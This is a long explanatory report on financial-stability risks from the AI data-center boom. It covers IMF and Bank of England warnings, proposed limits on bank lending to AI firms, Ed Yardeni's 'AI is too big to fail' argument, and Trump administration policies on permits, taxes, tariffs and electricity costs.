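The Fed had already reported concerns about AI in November 2025, when some of the people in financial markets surveyed for its *Financial Stability Report* named a souring of sentiment toward AI as a risk. The same month, the European Central Bank warned in its *Financial Stability Review* that the mood in markets could change abruptly if AI companies' earnings disappointed. Europe's exposure is similar to Britain's, since European investment funds, insurers and pension funds own large amounts of American technology shares.

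Some people in Bangkok thought the worry about debt was overdone. Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, pointed out that the biggest cloud companies had entered the boom with plenty of cash. But the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centers and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That would average 3.6 percent of GDP a year, more than the country spent on building its railroads, its power grid or the internet.

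The table compares the 2026 reports from the IMF and the Bank of England.

| Report | Trigger | How losses would spread | Stated likelihood | Stated severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, financial stability, 13 October | AI investment or profits weaken | Borrowing, concentrated holdings, circular deals | One of three risks chosen partly for likelihood | Banks resilient overall, but 22% of bank assets at banks below capital limits |
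| IMF, world economy, 13 October | AI or its profits disappoint and investors lose confidence | US investment, Asian exports, share prices | None given | Up to 1.3 points off world growth in 2028 |
| Bank of England, 7 July | Stretched AI share prices fall | Borrowing to buy shares, private credit, opaque AI debt | Several shocks at once more likely | UK banks and consumers resilient |
| Bank of England, late November | AI fails to deliver the expected profits | Complex and circular AI debt | Stress in one area more likely to spread | Spillovers limited so far |

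The 22 percent figure comes from the combined stress scenario, so the AI trigger listed in its row accounts for only part of it. None of these sources, including the BIS's June warning, gives a probability of a bust.

### What the IMF wants regulators to do

耿 and 刘 report that the IMF urged governments to focus on resilience, transparency and preparation because they have limited room to support their economies after a shock. For AI, its main advice was to limit borrowing and lenders' reliance on short-term money to fund long-term loans. Two of the tools it proposed apply to banks.

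The first is a higher capital requirement for loans to a particular sector. Suppose a bank lends $10 billion to a neocloud and has to fund 10 percent of the loan with its own capital. A loss of more than $1 billion would use capital that the bank needs for its other loans. If the regulator raises the requirement to 15 percent, the bank can lose $1.5 billion before that happens.

The higher requirement also makes the loan more expensive. If the bank's shareholders want a return of 12 percent and its other funding costs 5 percent, the cost of the money it lends rises from 5.7 to 6.05 percent, or by $35 million a year on $10 billion. That increase is small for a borrower whose bonds yield 15 percent, so the rule would protect the bank more than it would slow the boom.

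The second tool is a concentration limit, which caps how much a bank can lend to the sector as a whole. International rules already stop a bank from lending more than a quarter of its core capital to any one borrower. But a bank with $50 billion of core capital can still lend $12.5 billion to each of ten AI companies, or $125 billion in total. If all ten got into trouble together and the bank lost a quarter of that money, the loss would be about $31 billion, more than 60 percent of its core capital. With a limit of $25 billion for all AI companies combined, the same bust would cost it about $6 billion.

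Switzerland offers a precedent for treating one sector differently. It has made its banks hold extra capital against home mortgages for most of the time since 2013. AI loans may be harder to identify than mortgages, however. A regulator would have to decide whether to count a loan to a power plant that mainly serves a data center, or a general loan to Microsoft, as AI lending.

Limits on banks can also push the lending elsewhere. In the earlier example of a failed data center, most of the bank's exposure came through a private credit fund. A limit on direct loans would not have covered that exposure, and might have encouraged the bank to lend more through the fund. An effective rule would have to cover loans to funds according to what the funds own, but regulators often lack the records to check that.

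This is why transparency is on the IMF's list. If companies had to publish the terms of their guarantees and circular deals, lenders could see how much a hyperscaler would owe if it left its data centers, and whether someone else had a claim on the same chips. Lenders could then charge risky borrowers more from the start, although disclosure wouldn't reduce the debt itself. It might also keep lenders from abandoning sound borrowers in a panic because they can't tell them from risky ones.

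Timing is a problem for all of these measures. Regulators prefer to raise capital requirements in good times, and they usually give banks many months to comply. A bank may meet a higher requirement during a slump by lending less, which is the outcome the rule is meant to prevent. Regulators would probably have done best to impose limits on AI lending before October 2026.

No major regulator appears to have adopted the IMF's limits on AI lending by early December, and the recent trend has been toward looser rules. In December 2025 the Bank of England cut its benchmark for bank capital from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. The Standard reports that this was the first cut since the 2008 crisis and came with a warning about AI valuations. The Bank reasoned that British banks had plenty of capital and that most of the risks lay abroad or outside the banks. That is defensible, but banks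 lend to the firms outside, so risks to those firms are hard to separate from risks to the banks. The same month, two US bank regulators withdrew 2013 guidance that had discouraged banks from lending to companies already deep in debt.

The Bank of England started an exercise in December 2025 in which banks, private credit funds and other investors report how they would each respond to a severe shock. Their answers should show whether many of them plan to sell the same assets to the same buyers, which a stress test of individual banks can't detect. Final results are due in 2027.

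### Do these institutions warn too often?

The IMF had already called markets complacent a year before its AI warning. The *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) said the IMF's models put the prices of shares and other risky assets well above what fundamentals could justify, and that this raised the risk of sharp corrections. The S&P 500 stood at around 6,640 on the day the report was published. On 4 December 2026, after two months of falls, it was at 7,297, so anyone who sold on the 2025 warning had missed a gain of about 10 percent.

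The IMF also failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis. In April 2006 it argued that banks had made the financial system more resilient by passing their credit risk on to a wider group of investors. Many of those investors turned out to have borrowed heavily, often from the same banks. This is a reason to be cautious about the similar argument that private credit funds and insurers are safer owners of data-center debt than banks.

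In an earlier edition of its stability report, the IMF answered the complaint about timing. It explained that it doesn't try to predict shocks but looks for weaknesses that would make them worse, as a risk manager does inside a bank. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) from April added that recent market performance is not enough to judge risk. Share prices can rise for years while the borrowing behind them grows.

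Several quiet years after a warning are poor evidence that the danger was imaginary. If the true chance of a crash is 15 percent a year, an institution that correctly warns of the risk every year will still look wrong in 85 percent of years. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash over five years is about 56 percent.

But the warnings are almost impossible to disprove, because an institution that says a correction could happen isn't wrong if none does. If it published even a rough probability, others could check its record over time, as they can with weather forecasters. Central banks have an understandable reason to hesitate, since an official estimate of a 30 percent chance of a crash could itself cause widespread selling.

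For now, it is fairer to judge the IMF on whether it identified the right weaknesses. Its October report pointed to AI companies with heavy debts and low profits, and CoreWeave's bonds fell sharply that week. But investors had been growing warier of CoreWeave's debt since the summer, so the IMF's warning was not early. Its larger claim, that links between banks and nonbanks would spread the losses, was still untested in early December because no large AI borrower had defaulted.

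## What did Ed Yardeni mean by "AI is too big to fail"?

Four days after the IMF's October warning, the market strategist Ed Yardeni told investors that the trouble in AI debt was good news. His note, *US MARKET CALL* (Yardeni, 2026), has the subtitle "Yes, AI Is Too Big To Fail." The free first part covers bonds and doesn't explain the phrase. The rest, which starts with company earnings, is for subscribers only.

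### Yardeni's record

Yardeni coined the term "bond vigilantes" in July 1983 for bond investors who discipline borrowers by demanding higher yields. Government debt has been on his list of worries for more than 45 years, according to 许's *“大多头”Ed Yardeni：现在别追AI股，有AI疲劳了*, a Chinese account of an August 2026 interview with MarketWatch. Yardeni said he would start worrying about a debt crisis when the vigilantes did.

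Yardeni is better known as an optimist about American shares. In August 2020 he predicted a "Roaring 2020s," and the S&P 500 has more than doubled since then. By August 2026 he had raised his year-end forecast for the index from 7,700 to 8,400 and saw an 80 percent chance that the good times would last through the decade. His record deserves some respect, but US shares rise in most years, so a steady optimist will usually be right. That record is little evidence of whether he would see a financial crisis coming.

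Yardeni was more cautious about AI companies than about the market. In the August interview he advised against buying AI shares because it was hard to tell the winners from the companies that might fail. He suggested buying a fund that owns the whole Nasdaq 100 instead. On 15 September, three weeks before the market peaked, he cut his year-end forecast to 7,900 and urged caution, as he recounts in *Time To Sound The All Clear Signal?* (Yardeni, 2026).

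He also treats other people's fear as a reason to buy shares. In August, *Peak Fear?* (Yardeni, 2026) cited the billionaire Ray Dalio's warning of a US debt crisis as evidence of plenty of pessimism. The level of pessimism may help an investor decide when to buy, but it can't show whether a company will be able to repay its bonds.

### The argument of 17 October

The free part of the note, which Yardeni wrote with his colleague Toby Hearst, makes six claims:

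1. Bond investors are charging risky AI borrowers such as CoreWeave and Oracle more, as they should.
2. More expensive credit will deflate the AI bubble without bursting it.
3. If some AI debts go bad anyway, the strongest AI companies and their protectors in government will clean up.
4. Money leaving AI bonds has gone into Treasuries and stopped their yields from rising.
5. The squeeze probably won't cause a recession or a credit crunch across the economy.
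6. It won't slow capital spending much either, because shortages of labor and materials, along with local opposition, had already slowed the building of data centers.

Yardeni hedges most of his predictions. He says higher borrowing costs "should" deflate the bubble, and he "doubts" that a recession will follow. He promises a clean-up without hedging, although he gives less support for it in the note than for anything else.

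The IMF would accept the claim about bond investors, since it also singled out AI companies with heavy debts and low earnings. The squeeze had begun before the October selloff. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that AI companies worldwide issued $23 billion of debt in September, down 80 percent from $113 billion in June. June may have been an unusually busy month, but a drop that large suggests that some borrowers couldn't get money on terms they liked. Parekh reached much the same conclusion as Yardeni two days after the note appeared. He expects companies to build the planned data centers, but more slowly and with more careful financing.

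### Four things that could be too big to fail

The phrase could mean that AI will last as a technology, that the leading AI companies will survive, that their lenders will be repaid, or that companies will keep spending heavily on data centers. Someone could believe one of these claims and reject the others.

Hardly anyone in this debate doubts that the technology will last, but investors could still lose money. The internet outlived the dot-com crash, while many of the companies that investors had backed did not. The investment strategist David Roche made this point a month before Yardeni's note, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026). He expects AI to reach full use, but thinks a financial crisis could come first.

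The survival of the leading companies fits the note best. Yardeni compares them to Michael Corleone in *The Godfather Part II*, who has too much at stake to let his brother Fredo ruin the family business. The note gives no figures for their strength, but the profits of Microsoft and Nvidia make the claim plausible. (In the film, Michael protects the family by having Fredo killed, so the comparison is not very encouraging for anyone who has lent Fredo money.)

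A strong company could take over a failed company's data centers without the lenders being fully repaid. Suppose a neocloud fails owing $8 billion, and Microsoft buys its data centers for $5 billion. The computers keep running and Microsoft gets them cheaply. One could fairly say that Microsoft had cleaned up the mess, but the lenders would still have lost $3 billion. It is unclear from the note whether a clean-up would have to include repaying the lenders.

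The difference matters more to the institutions in the previous section than to Yardeni's readers. If a fund puts $100 into the shares of each of two AI companies, and one triples while the other goes bankrupt, the fund turns $200 into $300. A lender who put $100 into the bonds of each gets back $100 from the winner and perhaps $40 from the loser, plus some interest. A boom in which many companies fail can therefore be good for shareholders but bad for lenders such as insurers and private credit funds.

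The note does offer a reason to believe the last meaning, that spending will continue. Suppose the country has enough electricians, transformers and building permits for 60 data centers this year, and lenders are willing to pay for 80. If lenders cut back to 70, builders still complete 60. Yardeni was in effect arguing that in October lenders were offering more money than builders could use. The argument fails if lenders cut back to 40, because builders could then complete only 40.

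The shortages also hurt companies that borrowed expecting a quick build-out, though a slower one may be safer for the economy. A company that owes $8 billion at 7 percent pays $560 million in interest for each year that its data center stands unfinished and earns no rent.

### Can expensive credit deflate a bubble gently?

In principle, higher financing costs can reduce AI investment gradually, starting with the projects most likely to lose money. Suppose three planned data centers would earn 7, 10 and 14 percent a year. If financing costs 6 percent, companies build all three. At 9 percent they drop the one earning 7 percent, and at 12 percent they build only the one earning 14 percent.

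This works smoothly for data centers that nobody has started, but a company can't simply drop debts it already has. Say a neocloud has to replace $10 billion of loans and has $1.2 billion a year available for interest. If lenders expect it to survive, they charge 8 percent, or $800 million a year, which it can pay. If they expect it to default, they charge 15 percent, or $1.5 billion a year, which it can't pay, so it defaults. The lenders are right in both cases, even though the company's business is the same. Credit discipline can therefore change from gentle to destructive very quickly when enough lenders change their minds.

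American shale oil is a fairly encouraging precedent. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, lenders pulled back from weak drillers, and dozens went bankrupt over the next two years. Drilling fell by more than half, but the US economy kept growing. However, conditions were more favorable then, because cheap oil left drivers with more money to spend and interest rates were close to zero. The shale boom was also smaller relative to the economy than AI investment is now.

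Telephone carriers fared much worse when the dot-com boom ended, though the banks mostly survived. If the AI boom ended the same way, Yardeni would be wrong that it would deflate gently, but he might still be right that the financial system as a whole would hold up.

The argument is also weak because lenders are squeezing companies that do only a small part of the spending. CoreWeave's planned capital expenditure for 2026 is about 5 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned together. If there is a bubble, most of it is in those four companies' budgets, which the price of CoreWeave's bonds hardly affects. The four can still borrow cheaply, which lets them keep up the spending race that the BIS described. Their shareholders may restrain them more than lenders do, judging by the fall in Alphabet's shares after its October results.

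A year earlier, the usual case for calm was that the biggest technology companies were paying for their investments out of operating cash flow. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted two analysts at the bank ING, Jan Frederik Slijkerman and Timothy Rahill, who found this reassuring. By the third quarter of 2026, operating cash flow no longer covered investment at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta, so optimists now have to rely more on lenders to tell good projects from bad ones.

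### Who would clean up after a failure?

Yardeni's confidence in bond investors is hard to reconcile with the promised clean-up because of moral hazard. If lenders believed that Nvidia or the government would cover their losses, they would have no reason to charge CoreWeave 15 percent.

Market prices don't show how much rescue lenders already expect. The mid-October cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt could reflect a one-in-six yearly risk of default with no expectation of rescue, or a one-in-three risk with an even chance that somebody repays the debt in full. In the second case, the insurance price would understate CoreWeave's risk of failure, and lenders would be charging it too little interest even at these rates.

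The strongest companies could afford one rescue. On the higher estimate, CoreWeave owes about $50 billion. If its lenders would otherwise recover only 40% of that, covering their losses would cost $30 billion, less than half of Nvidia's profit for the latest quarter. But several failures at once would be much harder to cover, because the potential rescuers also have large obligations. Roche estimates that the hyperscalers and AI labs have $604 billion of visible debts and lease liabilities, plus $2.4 trillion of further lease and purchase commitments off their balance sheets.

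It is also unclear which companies would do the rescuing. The note lists Oracle among the "dodgier" borrowers, but Oracle is also a hyperscaler and one of the five largest AI spenders.

Events in November suggested that a private rescue could depend heavily on Nvidia. When Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive, the investor Steve Eisman, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave had formed a kind of "virtual holding company." According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Jensen Huang's Resignation Ends the AI Trade as One Block* (2026), he expected Huang's departure to dissolve it. Investors would then have to judge each AI company separately, without assuming that Nvidia would support its customers.

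Huang returned after 11 days. That day, Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent, and those of the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius rose more than 20 percent, according to *Huanging On To The Bucking Bull* (Yardeni, 2026). Both neoclouds lost more than 10 percent the next day. Chip shares in general swung almost as widely, so it's hard to say how much of this reflected hopes of support from Nvidia. But lenders can hardly count on a rescue that might depend on who runs one chipmaker.

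Yardeni also counted on the AI companies' protectors in government, who lost ground when Democrats won Congress in November. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, rejected Yardeni's slogan almost word for word in *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026). He wants Congress to declare that taxpayers won't bail out the industry or its investors, who may be taking risks because they expect a bailout. Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, suggests in The Next Web's *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* that AI has grown large enough for policymakers to discuss it as an issue for the whole economy. Schmid sees the industry's size as a reason to watch it closely, whereas Yardeni finds it reassuring.

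### What the fall in Treasury yields showed

Treasury yields stopped rising in mid-October, as Yardeni noted, and in early December they were still slightly below their mid-October level. This helped home buyers and companies outside AI.

Yardeni also took the flow of money into Treasuries as confirmation that yields had risen earlier because the economy was growing faster than expected. But nervous investors buy Treasuries whatever caused the earlier rise, so the purchases can't confirm his explanation.

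Two days before his note of 17 October, Yardeni had instead attributed the fall in yields to doubts about growth, an explanation that better supports his view of the earlier rise. But if AI investment matters so much to growth that doubts about it can move the Treasury market, a squeeze on AI credit is a bigger threat to the economy than he allowed in the note.

AI companies may also have pushed yields up by borrowing so much, as Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* argued on 9 October. If so, yields would fall if these companies borrowed less, even if growth stayed strong. The timing doesn't fit very well, because AI debt issuance had fallen sharply by September but yields kept rising until mid-October. Inflation and the Fed's rate increase probably had more influence.

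### Would the damage stay within AI?

Yardeni and the institutions disagree less than their headlines suggest. Like Yardeni, the IMF doesn't forecast a US recession. In August, Yardeni gave his roaring decade an 80 percent chance, which still left a one-in-five chance of something worse. A financial regulator would consider that a large risk and plan for it, while an investor might reasonably buy shares anyway.

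Yardeni differs from the IMF, the BIS and the Bank of England on what would happen if large AI borrowers began to default. The three institutions worry that losses could spread through private credit funds, insurers and company guarantees. In the free part of his note, Yardeni mentions none of these and dismisses comparisons with the credit excesses before 2008 without explaining why they are wrong.

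On 1 August the firm's newsletter, Yardeni QuickTakes, reported that a hedge fund had collapsed without bringing down the market. In late November *US MARKETS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) added that the equal-weight S&P 500, which counts each company equally, had not fallen 10 percent, the drop investors call a correction. Yardeni took this as evidence that the economy's strength did not depend on AI alone.

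The equal-weight index is good evidence that shareholders didn't expect an AI slump to ruin other companies. It is weaker evidence about lenders, whose losses on private loans can stay hidden for months. The failure of one hedge fund is even weaker evidence of what would happen if many large borrowers defaulted together. The Bank of England had seen only limited spillovers by late November, but did not conclude they would stay limited.

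### Did Yardeni change his view?

Within a week of the note, Yardeni was taking the shortage of money more seriously. On 22 October, he asked in *AI Credit Crunch?* (Yardeni, 2026) whether there was enough capital to pay for everyone's AI plans. Meta had just given reason for concern by spending more cash than it took in, even though its revenue was up 26 percent on a year earlier. On 26 October, Yardeni called high borrowing costs, uncertain returns and scarce capital a "potentially toxic trifecta."

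By then he had sorted the limits on the AI boom into financial, physical and political ones. The financial limits were doubts about returns and the supply of capital. Data centers also faced physical limits, such as electricity shortages, and growing opposition from communities. Ma reports that Yardeni thought share prices could fall much further if any of these limits got worse, because AI now drove so much of corporate earnings and economic growth. He nonetheless called the constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom," since scarce money would go to better projects and companies would be less likely to overbuild.

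Economists at the research firm Oxford Economics also saw an advantage in a slower build-out. It would reduce demand for chips and other parts, which would ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates. This benefit differs from Yardeni's because it would help borrowers throughout the economy, even if AI investors were disappointed.

If constraints are considered healthy, almost any news can be read as a sign that the boom will continue, because easy credit keeps construction going and tight credit makes it last longer. The theory needs a point at which a constraint becomes harmful, and Yardeni did not name one.

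On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent, its worst day since April 2025, and chip shares fell 12 percent. *We Promised You Buying Opportunities After The Midterms* (Yardeni, 2026) attributed this to fears of what the Democrats' victory would do to AI investment, the economy's "golden goose," and concluded that the fall was the buying opportunity Yardeni had been waiting for. Three days later he described the backlash against AI as a speed bump rather than a roadblock. By 17 November, in *The AI Trade Is Dead, Long Live The AI Trade!* (Yardeni, 2026), he thought all three kinds of constraint were at work.

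Shares kept falling until 20 November. The next day, in an earlier *US MARKETS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026), he admitted that he had expected a smaller drop, and he cut his year-end S&P 500 forecast again, to 7,500. He kept his forecast of 10,000 by 2029 and predicted 8,500 to 9,000 for the end of 2027. 凤凰网's *标普500七连跌后华尔街最大多头低头* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, ranks that among the most bullish forecasts from the Wall Street strategists Bloomberg follows.

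Yardeni still saw no bear market coming, "simply because we don't see an impending recession." But in the August interview he had said that bear markets can happen without a recession, as in 2022. A week after the cut, he acknowledged that a bear market was possible, but expected any such market to be short and shallow, like the one in 2022.

He now based his optimism mainly on earnings. At the November low, investors were paying 16.4 times the profit analysts expected from S&P 500 companies over the next year, down from about 20 times in August. Nvidia looked even cheaper, at 8.1 times expected profit and a market value of $3.02 trillion.

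Those ratios are only as reliable as the profit forecasts behind them. For Nvidia, the forecasts imply a profit of about $373 billion over the next year, over 40 percent more than it would earn by repeating its latest quarter four times. If customers cut their orders and profit instead fell to half its current pace, the same share price would be about 23 times earnings. The shares look cheap if AI spending continues, but investors were doubting that it would. Yardeni himself warned on 21 November that tighter US export controls could reduce demand for chips and cause chipmakers' earnings to grow more slowly or even fall.

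On 1 December Yardeni concluded that economic fundamentals had not justified the size of November's "AI Panic Attack." He also wrote that he had called the market's bottom on 21 November. But in his 28 November post, he dated that call to the evening of the 23rd, after shares had already soared on Huang's return, and worded it more cautiously, saying the index "may have bottomed."

Over these six weeks, he lowered his forecast for the year and gave more weight to the limits on AI spending, but he continued to believe that the boom would last and the economy would avoid a recession. AI shares fell sharply and a weak jobs report came out on 4 December, three days after he declared the panic excessive.

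## What has the Trump administration done to promote data centers?

Yardeni expected AI's protectors in government to help deal with any failures. President Trump is the most enthusiastic of them, but his administration has mostly helped by making data centers quicker or cheaper to build, which won't repay lenders if a data center later stands empty. A measure resembles a backstop only if it puts public money at risk, as a loan or guarantee does, and the administration seems to have taken few such risks on data centers.

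### Permits and federal land

On 21 January 2025, his second day in office, Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. The companies were to raise the money themselves. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help them get electricity.

The main federal measures came on 23 July 2025, when the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of policy recommendations, and Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The order covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, roughly what 80,000 American homes use. Trump told agencies to speed up their reviews and make federal land available. The land can include military bases if a project fits defense priorities, according to the American Public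 Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.

Trump also asked the Army to consider a new general permit that would let developers fill small areas of wetland without applying for individual permission. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers took the more modest step of adding data centers to an existing permit for commercial buildings, which has a half-acre limit.

The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and invited proposals from developers. The law firm Pillsbury advised that companies that moved early would probably benefit most.

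These measures remove only federal obstacles. Most data centers are on private land, where local zoning boards and state utility regulators have more say than the federal government.

### Taxes and tariffs

The tax law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025 lets any business deduct the full cost of new equipment from its taxable profit in the first year. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, the owner of a $10 billion data center with $7.5 billion of equipment would save $1.58 billion in tax immediately. Deducting the cost evenly over five years would save the same total. At an interest rate of 7 percent, getting the money early is worth about $190 million, or less than 3 percent of the equipment's price.

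The deduction helps Microsoft more than CoreWeave, because a company without profits has no tax bill to reduce. For the same reason, it would do little for a company that lost its profits in a bust.

Trump's tariffs on steel, aluminum and copper have made data center buildings and grid equipment more expensive, but he has spared computing equipment, the largest cost. In April 2025 he exempted computers, servers and chips from his broad tariffs on imports. In January 2026 he put a 25 percent tariff on a few advanced AI chips but exempted chips used in American data centers.

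If a 25 percent tariff applied to all the equipment in the example, it would add almost $1.9 billion to the cost. The exemptions could therefore be worth much more than the tax deduction, although they only spare companies a cost that the administration itself would have imposed.

### Where public money is at risk

A less noticed section of the July 2025 order came closest to a backstop. In it, Trump told the Commerce Department to start a program of financial support for large data centers and the power plants, chip factories and other projects that serve them. The support could include loans, grants and tax incentives, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Only the loans would expose the government to a later default; a grant costs taxpayers a fixed amount whether or not the data center succeeds. The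 order could not fund the program itself, because only Congress can appropriate money.

The Energy Department has given power companies loans and loan guarantees. In October 2025 it guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to American Electric Power to rebuild about 5,000 miles of power lines. The next month it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years. The risk to public money is small. The government would lose money on the reactor only if Constellation, one of the country's largest power companies, couldn't repay.

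The government also became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, when it converted about $8.9 billion of grants into a stake of roughly 10 percent. The stake loses value when investors sell chip shares, but it doesn't oblige the government to support data center lenders.

The table sorts the main measures by what they do for a company building a data center. The last two, from 2026, concern electricity.

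| Measure | Form | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and federal land, July 2025 | Executive order | Removes an obstacle |
| Immediate deduction for equipment, July 2025 | Law | Lowers a cost |
| Exemption from the AI chip tariff, January 2026 | Presidential proclamation | Lowers a cost |
| Loans and guarantees to power companies, autumn 2025 | Energy Department lending | Puts public money at risk |
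| Intel stake, August 2025 | Agreement with the company | Puts public money at risk |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge, 2026 | Voluntary promise | Raises a cost, may reduce opposition |
| Demand that data centers generate their own power, October 2026 | Social media post | Raises a cost, may reduce opposition |

### Who pays for the power

By 2026 electricity had become the administration's main political problem with data centers. In January the White House and several governors urged PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new power plants through 15-year contracts. In March, at the White House, large technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to keep households from paying for data centers through their electricity bills. Trump was due to announce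 on 23 July that 23 governors had also signed, according to *WATCH LIVE* (Rowe, 2026).

An AI bust could raise electricity bills for households that never invested in AI, even if data centers initially cover their own power costs. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on a power plant and lines for a new data center and recovers the cost over 20 years, at about $200 million a year including interest. If the data center closes after four years, the utility will try to collect the remaining payments from its other customers. Split among a million households, that would add $200 a year to each one's bills.

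In August Trump was still defending data centers with few concessions. In a post on the 31st, he urged communities to "let Data Reign" and wrote that only places that wanted to be "backwards and poor" should refuse them. Vice President JD Vance, also quoted in ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026), was more conciliatory. He attributed about 99 percent of the backlash to higher utility bills and thought companies could avoid it by building power plants along with their data centers.

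Seven weeks later, on 21 October, Trump adopted a similar position. He wrote that new large data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity," in a post quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says Data Centers Must Provide Own Electricity* (2026). He wanted them to give or sell any surplus to the local community or the grid, and suggested that developers pay a "dividend" to communities, residents or both. Republican candidates facing angry voters had been pressing him to take this position, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Desperate Data Center Pivot* (2026).

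Trump's social media post doesn't bind companies. He also didn't specify how large the dividend should be, who would qualify, who would fund it or when it would start, as EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) noted.

If companies did build their own plants, the loss in the example would move from households to the data center's owners and lenders. The lenders might not mind very much, because a power plant connected to the grid can sell electricity to other customers, while chips lose value quickly in a bust. The larger problem for developers is that a private plant takes money and time to build, and both were scarce by October.

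Vance's explanation of the backlash was also too narrow. Ranchers in Texas worried about water, and CBPP (2026), a left-leaning think tank, lists air pollution and noise among the complaints about data centers. A gas-fired plant next to a data center could make both worse.

### What officials said as AI shares fell

On the day of Trump's post, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told a private investor conference in New York, "I don't see a systemic problem." According to Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, Bessent rejected comparisons with the dot-com bubble, arguing that the leading AI companies are profitable and that their founders and executives have large amounts of their own money at stake. He also expected AI to raise productivity substantially. 金融界's *贝森特淡化AI泡沫风险* (2026), a Chinese account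 of the event, adds that he thought AI and data-center companies had poorly explained the benefits to ordinary Americans.

The selloff continued the next day. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) covers Bessent's remarks alongside the plunge in Meta's shares after the company reported negative free cash flow.

Bessent's first reason holds for Nvidia and Microsoft but not for CoreWeave, whose debt was the immediate worry. The second is weak because Lehman Brothers' employees owned around 30 percent of the firm when it collapsed, and their stakes didn't stop it from borrowing too much. Both reasons are also about the companies, but systemic risk depends mostly on who lent to them and how much those lenders had borrowed.

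Bessent's opinion matters because the Treasury secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the group of US regulators responsible for spotting systemic risks. But a Treasury secretary who admitted fearing a crisis might start one, so his public calm is little evidence of what the Treasury believes in private. Former Treasury secretary Janet Yellen also questioned the setting, telling the Financial Times that she had always made sure journalists could attend her talks so that nobody appeared to get privileged information. Tickets to Bessent's talk cost at least $7,500. The Treasury replied that he had made the same remarks in public before and that the event had raised over $1 million to fight poverty.

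According to 董 (2026) in *贝森特“安抚华尔街”*, Bessent told CNBC on 28 October that the Treasury was monitoring AI financing, including the bonds with double-digit yields, but that he did not consider it a problem at all. He said that neoclouds were only a small part of the industry, that deals were still closing, and that Meta's decision to sell shares instead of borrowing showed that the market could adjust. Elon Musk had warned the previous Sunday that more than 200 neoclouds faced failure or mergers.

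The two men may not have disagreed much, since 200 small companies can fail without endangering the largest ones. Bessent was right that neoclouds account for little of the spending, and Meta's share sale is reassuring because shareholders can't demand their money back. But the IMF was worried about the lenders. A neocloud's failure might barely affect Microsoft and still cause serious losses for a private credit fund that had lent to several others like it.

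In the same interview, Bessent said another Federal Reserve rate increase would not necessarily be a mistake, and he did not ask the Fed to help borrowers. He expected borrowing costs to fall once the conflict with Iran ended and energy became cheaper. This was a departure for an administration whose president had long demanded lower rates.

### Does promotion make a bust worse?

Trump's main arguments for data centers are that they keep the United States ahead of China, make the economy grow, and bring jobs and tax revenue to the places that host them. In August he wrote that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement," and he also predicted that data centers could be "bigger than oil."

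The growth argument has some support, although AI contributed only about 0.3 percentage points to economic growth in 2025 after subtracting imports. The jobs argument is weaker, because a data center takes many workers to build but few to run. Tax revenue depends on the terms of each deal, and states have often offered exemptions to attract data centers. The research group Good Jobs First projects that Texas's exemption will cost $3.3 billion.

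Of the reasons to promote data centers, competition with China is the hardest to weigh against financial risk. A government might sensibly want more data centers than the market would pay for, as it might want more shipyards. But if companies build for strategic reasons and borrow as though the data centers will make money, their lenders can lose money even if the United States outcompetes China.

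Critics argue that public support encourages companies to overbuild, and the contest model shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, five companies together spent $800 billion competing for a prize worth $1,000 billion. If the government pays 10 percent of the cost of every data center, each company can afford to build more and has to do so to keep up with the others, so total building rises to about $889 billion. The companies still pay $800 billion of this, and taxpayers pay the other $89 billion. The companies' combined profit stays at $200 billion because they use the whole subsidy to compete with one another.

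If the prize then turns out to be worth only $700 billion, the companies lose $100 billion, as they did without the subsidy. Taxpayers also lose their $89 billion, which nearly doubles the total loss.

This overstates the problem, because extra data centers have some use, as the BIS assumed in its own model, and federal help with taxes is probably worth far less than 10 percent of the cost. Faster permits may have a larger effect than the tax break. Yardeni thought that shortages and local opposition were keeping companies from overbuilding, and permits are one of the few limits that a president can loosen. Quicker building is a benefit if demand for AI holds up, but otherwise it will lead to more empty buildings and more debt.

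Officials' enthusiasm for data centers could also make lenders less careful, even without a government loan or guarantee. Lenders who hear that data centers are vital to beating China may suspect that no administration would let many of them fail.

### States and towns push back

In 2025, state leaders of both parties competed for data centers with tax breaks and promises of new infrastructure. By August 2026, Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida were hurrying to join the opposition to data centers, according to *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026).

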